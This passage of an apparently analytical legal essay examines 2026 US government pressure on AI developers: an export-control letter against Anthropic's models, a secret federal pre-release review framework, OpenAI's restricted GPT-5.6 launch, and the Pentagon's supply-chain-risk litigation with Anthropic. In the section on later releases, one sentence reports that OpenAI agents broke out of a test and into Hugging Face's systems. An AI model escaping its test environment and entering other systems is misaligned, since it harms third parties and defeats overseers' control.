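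Commerce could also argue that giving people access to a model slowly hands over the model, because they can distill it by sending it an enormous number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities in this way.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can work backward from it to something like the source code through a difficult and inefficient process. By the same reasoning, a chat account should not count as a release merely because somebody might distill the model through it.

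The analogy is imperfect because BIS expressly excluded object code but has never done so for hosted models, so Commerce could call the exclusion a special case. But somebody with a chat account has none of the model, whereas somebody with object code has the whole program, so the engineer's case is in one way the easier of the two. Distillation produces a new model that imitates the old one without copying its weights, and it takes a huge number of questions. A company can look for accounts that behave this way and close them, which is a much smaller step than banning every foreigner.

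A third argument for the order is that export law lets officials act before anything goes wrong, and § 744.22 requires only an unacceptable risk. But a risk of diversion is a reason to require a license for an export, and it can't turn something else into an export. If a German firm wants to buy a machine tool from an Ohio factory, the risk that it will resell the tool to Russia may justify a license requirement. If the firm instead pays the factory to make a part on that tool, the part may need a license to leave the country, but nobody has exported the tool.

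BIS could change its interpretation of what counts as a release, because its 2016 statements appear in the explanation published with the rule, not in the rule. However, an agency that reverses a settled reading normally has to explain why, and the June letter was a poor place to do it. Congress also limited BIS's discretion by using the words "technology or source code" in the ECRA's definition of a deemed export.

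### Employees who handle the weights

The order has a much stronger legal basis when a British engineer who works for Anthropic downloads the weights in London. Anthropic has then sent the model out of the United States, so it doesn't matter whether the law calls the file technology or software, or whether a human can read it. The exclusion of object code covers only releases inside the country. Under § 734.17, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats sending encryption object code abroad as an export.

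Small changes in the facts matter a good deal:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
| --- | --- |
| A British employee in London downloads the weights | Yes |
| An American employee carries a copy to London on a laptop | Yes, whatever the employee's nationality |
| A German employee on a work visa opens the weights file in San Francisco | Yes if weights are technology; arguably no if they are object code |
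| A British employee in London starts a job on the Oregon server without opening the file | Probably not, because the employee has only potential access |
| Anthropic sends London an encrypted copy that meets BIS's standard, without the key | No, but passing on the key can require a license |

Whether weights are technology or object code is unsettled. When BIS added weights to the control list in 2025, it gave them a number containing an E, the code for technology. But weights also resemble object code, because a computer runs them and people can hardly read them. If a court accepted that comparison, a foreign employee in San Francisco could open the file without a license, while a colleague in London would need one to receive it. Export rules already make this odd distinction for ordinary compiled software.

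Even for the London download, Commerce needs a reason under one of its two provisions. Under § 744.22, that reason must be a risk that the weights will reach military spies. A foreign intelligence service could plausibly try to recruit someone at an AI company. But Lutnick covered every foreign employee and two weeks later exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction, so he can't have thought the risk was very high. Rozenshtein noted in June that a control on weights could also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

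### Was Fable 5 already published?

The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to published software or technology. Under § 734.7, an item is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance from a library or an open website. In the 2016 rulemaking, one commenter called posting on the internet a loophole because the site might be obscure. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the exception.

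The Harvard essay considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic because so many people had access to Fable 5. The defense is probably weaker than that, because users could get answers from the model but could not download its weights or pass them on. Anthropic was therefore restricting further dissemination about as tightly as it could. The defense is even weaker for Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organizations.

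The exception is more useful as a reply to Commerce's theory of release. Under that theory, there was a release only if using Fable 5 reveals the model. But if it does, Anthropic had been revealing the model to the general public for three days before the letter arrived, which looks a lot like publication. Commerce could argue that Anthropic revealed the model without publishing it, because the terms of use restricted what customers could do with it. That position is coherent, but a court would have to believe that hundreds of millions of people received controlled technology and that none of them could say what it was.

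Perversely, the exception would also have protected the weights from control if Anthropic had posted them on an open website on June 9, when no license requirement existed. They would no longer have been subject to the EAR on June 12, so the letter would not have applied to them, and any military in the world could have run the model with its safeguards removed. BIS can narrow the exception by regulation, as it did for some published encryption software, but not by an "is informed" letter, because such a letter covers only items already subject to the EAR.

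### The bill to control remote access

Five months before the order, the House voted to give Commerce much of the power that Lutnick then used. It passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The act's supporters were mainly worried about chips, because a Chinese company that can't buy an advanced American chip can get much the same computing power by renting time on one in someone else's data center.

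The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said a little more cautiously that existing law does "not explicitly cover" such access. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51 to 0. Members of both parties agreed that there was a gap, and the bill would have been largely pointless if hosted access were already an export.

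This is good evidence of how people understood the law, but it isn't conclusive. Courts give limited weight to what a later Congress thinks an earlier statute means, and here only one chamber had acted. Congress also sometimes passes laws only to remove doubt. Renting a chip is somewhat different from querying a model, because a chip's customer supplies the program while a model's customer receives information that might count as technology.

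The U.S. Congress' bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would have covered the German engineer. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". Her access from San Jose to a server in Oregon would meet that definition, so she would not have to be abroad. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but it would not need their approval.

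One cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner of Washington, told the House that the bill applied to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text has no such limit. He also gave "tools designed for offensive cyber operations" as an example of what the bill was meant to cover, which is quite close to the government's description of Mythos 5. Under this bill, the government could have defended an order like the one in June with a far better account of what Anthropic exported.

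The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists no later step. Pennsylvania Senator David McCormick's version went to the same committee in December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Lawmakers were still describing remote access as a loophole two weeks after the June order. On June 26, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a separate bill under which cloud companies could voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

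BIS has used its power over physical chips to limit remote access. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made some chip licenses conditional on the recipient screening its remote users. The rule of November 19 goes further by requiring a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster. In both rules BIS attached its conditions to the shipped chips and did not declare renting them out to be an export. This is the cautious approach if an agency doubts its power over access itself, but it does not help BIS restrict a model that its developer runs on American servers for a German customer.

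### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most American sanctions, might have been a better basis for the order. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the President can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The government would not have to show a release of technology. Treasury already uses the statute to restrict some cloud services for Russia, so controlling a service under it is at least possible.

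The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has its own problems as a basis for the order. The closest existing emergency order, Executive Order 13873 on information technology, was designed for imports, the Harvard essay notes, and agencies using it must determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. A German engineer in San Jose would not fit that category well. The President could declare a new emergency with broader terms, but the Berman Amendment would still bar him from using IEEPA to control "informational materials" such as books, films and news.

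The engineer's answer is text, and it looks like informational material. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company that has staff in Canada according to the law firm HSF Kramer, made this argument when it sued on June 23 over the June order. But Treasury exempts only materials that already exist, and Fable 5 writes each answer on request. A bug fix written at the engineer's request is more like a commissioned work than a magazine article, which is finished before a foreigner buys it. The statute does not draw this distinction, so a court might not accept it.

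The Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from IEEPA, also limits § 4817, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited. In § 4817, Congress barred Commerce from using its emerging-technology power on any technology "described in section 1702(b)", which contains IEEPA's exemptions. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the amendment as a limit that the EAR lacks, but that is right only for Lutnick's other provision, § 744.22. By citing § 4817, Lutnick exposed the order to the same argument about informational materials that he might have hoped to avoid by not using IEEPA.

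The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read IEEPA broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, it held 6–3 that the power IEEPA gives the President to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it grants a power of great economic or political importance. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

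The tariff ruling would not prevent a President from using IEEPA to cut off foreign customers. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives taxation to Congress, but IEEPA plainly allows a President to block foreign transactions. The ruling's reasoning counts more against the June order, even though Lutnick relied on a different statute, because he needed "release", a word that BIS had read narrowly for ten years, to cover a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users. The government would answer that controlling exports for national security is the ECRA's whole purpose, while IEEPA never mentions tariffs. That distinction is fair, and it probably makes the ruling a supporting argument for a challenger, not a decisive one. The stronger argument is BIS's 2016 explanation that access which reveals nothing is not a release.

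## How voluntary is the government's review of new models?

The federal review of new AI models is formally voluntary. President Trump set it up on June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, with no penalty for developers that don't take part. But later that month, OpenAI held back a finished model at officials' request and released it to the public only after they agreed. Critics say this amounts to licensing without a law, while the companies mostly describe it as cooperation.

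### What the order provides

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework. Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency) lead the group.

The classified benchmark measures how well a model can hack. The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that scores above a certain threshold. The director of the NSA has the final say, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has to ask the government whether its next model is covered.

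The order describes the framework as voluntary. A developer first asks whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security rules. The developer and the government also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

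The 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, although news accounts often describe it as a wait before public release. The public usually gets the model after the partners do, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage may last.

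Trump also did not say what happens if officials dislike what they find. Under the order, a developer could give the government a model, learn that the NSA is alarmed by it, and still release it the next day. In section 3(c), Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute behind it, and the order invokes no particular statute.

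The order came out weeks late because officials were fighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the program should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The May draft would have given the government 90 days for its review. Accounts differ on whether that review was mandatory. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) describes a mandatory review that became voluntary. But New Kerala (2026), relaying CNN's reporting on May 21, called the draft review voluntary and mentioned a push for a window of about 14 days. CNN's account is probably more reliable because it dates from when the draft was circulating. If so, the review was already voluntary before the last-minute change shortened it.

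### The powers the order leaves alone

Under Section 5 of Trump's executive order, the order does not impair any authority the law grants to an agency. Most executive orders contain a similar clause. Commerce therefore kept all its export powers, and the Pentagon kept its power over what it buys.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June 12 letter to Anthropic a stark contradiction of section 3(c). The letter did contradict that section politically, but it did not violate the order, because section 3(c) only prevents an official from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power, and Lutnick cited export law. Even if the letter had breached section 3(c), a developer could not have sued over it, because under section 5 the order creates no right enforceable in court.

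A developer is therefore free to refuse the NSA's testers, and Commerce is free to send it a letter.

### The request to OpenAI

By late June, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House. The company thought it might have to stagger the launch. On June 24, Altman spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios.

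The next day, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati first reported that the government wanted a slower launch, in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. Axios reported that the request came from the offices of the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser. They wanted OpenAI to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Neither office has licensing power, but on the day Lutnick spoke with Altman, Lutnick's order had kept Fable 5 offline for 12 days.

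Officials gave security as the reason. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gives the comparison with Mythos some support. It reports that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as much output text.

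OpenAI did not think this made the model too dangerous to release. It wrote that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete, working attack by itself. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks that would work across many prompts.

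The limited preview began on Friday, June 26, with around 20 companies. Altman announced it on social media as "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch.

It is not entirely clear how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote that the partners' "participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reported that the government had to clear customers first, and attributed this to OpenAI. It is more likely that officials approved the customers, and OpenAI's wording is compatible with that.

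OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. The company agreed because it saw the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and hoped to help design a repeatable process for later models.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI met officials again. On Tuesday, July 7, a source confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had approval for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), dated July 8. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and neither OpenAI nor the government responded at first (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). OpenAI later said that it had received approval from the country's leadership, according to Fortune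 (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. That day Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. If the launch depended on those changes, officials were in effect setting conditions for release.

### Rules that only some companies have read

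The administration finished its framework by the August 1 deadline and then decided not to publish it. This surprised people waiting for it, because Trump had ordered a classified benchmark but had not asked for the framework to be secret. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

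Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework before officials presented it on August 4 to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The group included more than ten companies, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers, The Next Web reported, citing Semafor.

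Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from people who were briefed on the meetings and spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They describe a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither phrase is clearly defined. This sounds looser than the order, which ties the term to a measured level of hacking ability. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment where only certain employees can use it and their use is logged in detail. Several officials share responsibility for the review, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

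The framework leaves out open models and expressly does not restrict them after their release. This is an odd gap in a security program, since an open model as good at hacking as Fable 5 would be much harder to contain than a hosted one. The exemption may make more sense as industrial policy, since a review would slow American developers of open models but not their Chinese competitors.

It is also unclear how officials choose trusted partners and whether a foreign government can be one. Under the order, the developer and the government select partners together. In June, however, officials seem to have made the final decision on which organizations regained access to Mythos 5 and which customers got GPT-5.6 first. In July, Axios reported that the government and the companies were negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time". In September, The Next Web reported that the White House had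 been deciding who gets access to frontier models.

Early access to a new model is a large commercial advantage. A bank that gets the best available model for finding bugs a month before its competitors can repair its systems while theirs stay exposed, and a security firm with the same head start can win customers from its rivals. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says in its federal court filing *Complaint* (2026) that the government has published neither the names of the organizations that first regained access to Mythos 5 nor the criteria for choosing them. No published rule would prevent officials from giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats, a hypothetical case raised by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress.

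Several groups have asked to see the framework or the standards behind it:

- Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August 4 meeting, asking what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.
- Protect Democracy filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It wants the text, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, but not the classified thresholds.
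- More than 25 organizations signed a public letter in September. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left.

The best argument for secrecy, as The Next Web notes, is that a published review would show adversaries what the testers look for. That is a good reason to hide the tests, but a weak one for hiding who takes part, how long the review lasts and what happens to a developer that refuses. Secrecy may also weaken the program, because companies that don't know the terms may not opt in, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Yet officials told companies on August 4 that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

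The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it.

### Releases after GPT-5.6

Because the framework is private, much less is known about how officials handled later models. OpenAI released Astra by early September, after some of its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Next Web cites both events as the kind a pre-release review is meant to address, but it is unclear whether officials reviewed Astra, delayed it or asked for changes. Protect Democracy alleges "on information and belief" that the government applies the framework anew to each release. Lawyers use that phrase for something they think is true but can't yet prove.

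The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic promised on June 30 to give government testers early access to its most advanced models, and all three companies attended the August meeting, so their closed frontier models probably go through some review. It is unclear whether officials have held any of those models back, since there is no reporting on them as detailed as that on GPT-5.6.

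At the end of September the White House obtained another set of promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The commitment is about how companies check themselves, so it does not settle what happens when officials object to a launch.

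### The argument that this is licensing

Critics argue that AI developers now need a license in practice. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Commerce can force a model off the market within hours by private letter.
2. It did this to Anthropic after, by officials' account, the company refused a request.
3. A developer that receives a request must therefore expect that refusing could bring a letter.
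4. Officials use requests to decide who may use a model and when the public can have it.
5. A developer that must satisfy officials before launching, or risk losing its product, needs a license in all but name.

People with very different politics have concluded that the review is not really voluntary. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it, before Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 ran into trouble. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a system of soft compliance. She told Yicai that a company has no room to refuse once the White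 House decides that its model is a security risk.

The evidence for Commerce's power is strong, since Anthropic lost its product on the evening of the order, long before any judge could have ruled. A developer planning a launch has to care more about losing its product that quickly than about how a lawsuit might end a year later.

The claim about developers' expectations is harder to prove. The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and it is almost certainly right. But OpenAI could have noticed the threat and still had other reasons for agreeing, and none of the public statements show which reason was decisive.

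The claim that officials set conditions relies heavily on the case of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched before the framework existed. Officials may have been improvising then, and they may have become less strict since. But if they are still approving launches, the arrangement is in some ways worse for developers than an ordinary license. An applicant for a license can usually read the standard, get a written answer and appeal a refusal, whereas OpenAI received a request, went through more tests and was then allowed to launch.

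### The argument that companies consent

According to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline, so its cooperation did not begin with a threat. NIST had testing agreements with both companies well before that. Developers also have their own reasons to want the tests, since government testers may find a flaw the company missed, and no company wants criminals to use its new model to attack a hospital.

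Companies also gain in other ways. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to work more closely on security with defense and civilian agencies, although they may also face probing questions about their training data and model design. The large developers had a chance to influence the framework while officials were drafting it. Knowing its terms also gives them an advantage over smaller competitors who have to guess.

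Some AI companies want more government involvement. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Yicai, so it is hard to portray the company as unwilling to undergo any review. But it wants a system with independent evaluators, which is quite different from a phone call and a 90-minute deadline.

These points explain why a developer would hand over a model for testing, but they do much less to explain why OpenAI would keep a finished model from nearly all its customers. OpenAI expected a staggered release, but not a limit of about 20 companies or official approval of each one. If it had felt free to launch on June 26, it could have made GPT-5.6 broadly available then. It wrote instead that holding back was the strongest path to broad availability, so it apparently thought that going ahead could have delayed broad availability more than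 waiting would. It may have feared a letter from Lutnick, or only the loss of goodwill and influence over the framework.

On the public evidence, then, OpenAI probably agreed to the testing freely and to the restricted launch under pressure. This is an inference from its statements and from the timing, and other evidence could overturn it:

| Evidence | What would suggest consent | What would suggest a threat | What is known |
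| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's launch plans before June 12 | A small preview was already in them | The company planned an open launch until officials intervened | Altman said it had planned an open launch; Axios reported that it expected some staggering |
| The conversation on June 24 | Lutnick accepted that Altman could say no | Lutnick mentioned export controls or Anthropic | Lutnick wanted all relevant agencies to have tested and approved the model |
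| The framework's terms | A developer may leave the review, or launch over an objection, at no cost | Refusal affects contracts, early access or later reviews | The terms on refusal are not public |
| What happens after a refusal | Officials object and do nothing more | Commerce sends a letter | Commerce sent Anthropic a letter, but the two sides disagree about whether it had refused |

Friendly public statements are weak evidence that companies cooperate voluntarily, because a company that is afraid of the government will also call the talks collaborative. The lack of open conflict since July is weak evidence too, because if companies comply under threat, the government has no refusals to punish.

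The clearest test of whether the review is voluntary would be for a developer to release a powerful model over an official objection and see how Commerce responds, but few companies will take that risk. The government's internal messages about the GPT-5.6 request could settle much of the question sooner. They would also matter in court, where the constitutional test for coercion depends partly on what officials said and what power they held. Protect Democracy is suing mainly for the framework and its terms, so its lawsuit may not produce those messages. The framework would still show whether the administration ever promised developers in writing that they could refuse.

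## What other pressure can officials put on a developer?

Most of the government's other powers over an AI developer affect its customers and contracts. The Pentagon can stop buying from a company, the president can put military orders ahead of everyone else's, and Commerce can ask for something in return for a license. None of these powers directly forbids the release of a model, but they can make it very expensive to refuse an official. Anthropic experienced this in February 2026, more than three months before Commerce sent its export letter.

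### The dispute over military uses of Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military did with the model.

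That fall the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful operations.

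On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

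A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

### Two statutes and their effect on contractors

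Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those that run weapons or handle intelligence. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" such a system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its similar list of verbs ends with "otherwise manipulate", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

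The choice of statute also determined which court would hear a challenge. A supplier has 60 days to challenge a § 4713 exclusion and must do so in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), according to Hickey (2026), *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in the D.C. Circuit and one before Lin in San Francisco.

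Neither the president's order nor the label stopped Anthropic from selling to the public, but more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

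Contractors also had trouble working out what they had to do. A company might have used Claude to write part of a product years earlier, and the Pentagon had given no clear guidance on whether that counted. TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, and other associations argued that the determination imposed significant compliance burdens.

The rule narrowed in practice in the spring, after the first court orders. Contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work on covered systems but could use it for everything else, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. Government lawyers had by then backed away from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

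### The first rulings and Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 label on March 26. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. The law firm Jones Walker reported that the judges acknowledged "novel and difficult questions". But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during an active conflict.

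Lin gave her final ruling on August 27 and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

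Lin judged the officials' motive largely from what they had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael, in a four-page memo justifying the label, wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms silently. Lin did not accept this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and no official had called them a risk. The government's lawyers had also told her that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, in which case accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

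She also found that the label did not fit § 3252:

- Congress was concerned about covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.
- Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing showed that the Pentagon had considered any.
- Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

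The Pentagon's technical argument had weakened by then. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

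Lin also held that the government had violated due process by acting without notice or a hearing. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, mainly because it had not developed the argument.

### The D.C. Circuit's opposite conclusion

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the § 4713 exclusion was lawful. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, Judge Neomi Rao agreed with him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

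Most of the disagreement was about what the verbs meant. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without any bad intent. CCIA quotes him as writing that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Under his definitions, a company that restricts how the military may use its model controls the model to deny a use, even if the contract states the restriction openly.

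The majority also gave weight to the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might stop working during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The concern is fair for a military buyer, but it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, so the contract restrictions must be the main reason the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

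Henderson thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deception. She wrote that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She objected that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable is automatically a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

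*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a response to Lin's August decision, gives a good defense of the Pentagon. Joel Thayer, who filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a supplier may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do. It is also some reason to exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor, because Claude could otherwise reach the military inside another company's product, but it does not justify a ban on unrelated business.

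The two courts reached opposite conclusions on retaliation from much the same events. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech. The timing gives that view some support, since Hegseth threatened the label in a private meeting two days before Amodei's public refusal. He also tied the threat to one contract term. But Anthropic had already been arguing its case in public for weeks, and it is hard to explain why a memo about technical risk would discuss press coverage unless the coverage mattered.

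The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Both went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems, and they are the best evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the § 4713 exclusion was lawful. Both rulings can therefore stand for now. Anthropic remains excluded under § 4713, and Lin's order still blocks the other measures.

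Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive. The government's appeal of Lin's March order was on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

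The label had little direct effect on releases. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April and Fable 5 in June, while the Pentagon was excluding the company. Lin cited news reports that even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos in April.

### The Defense Production Act

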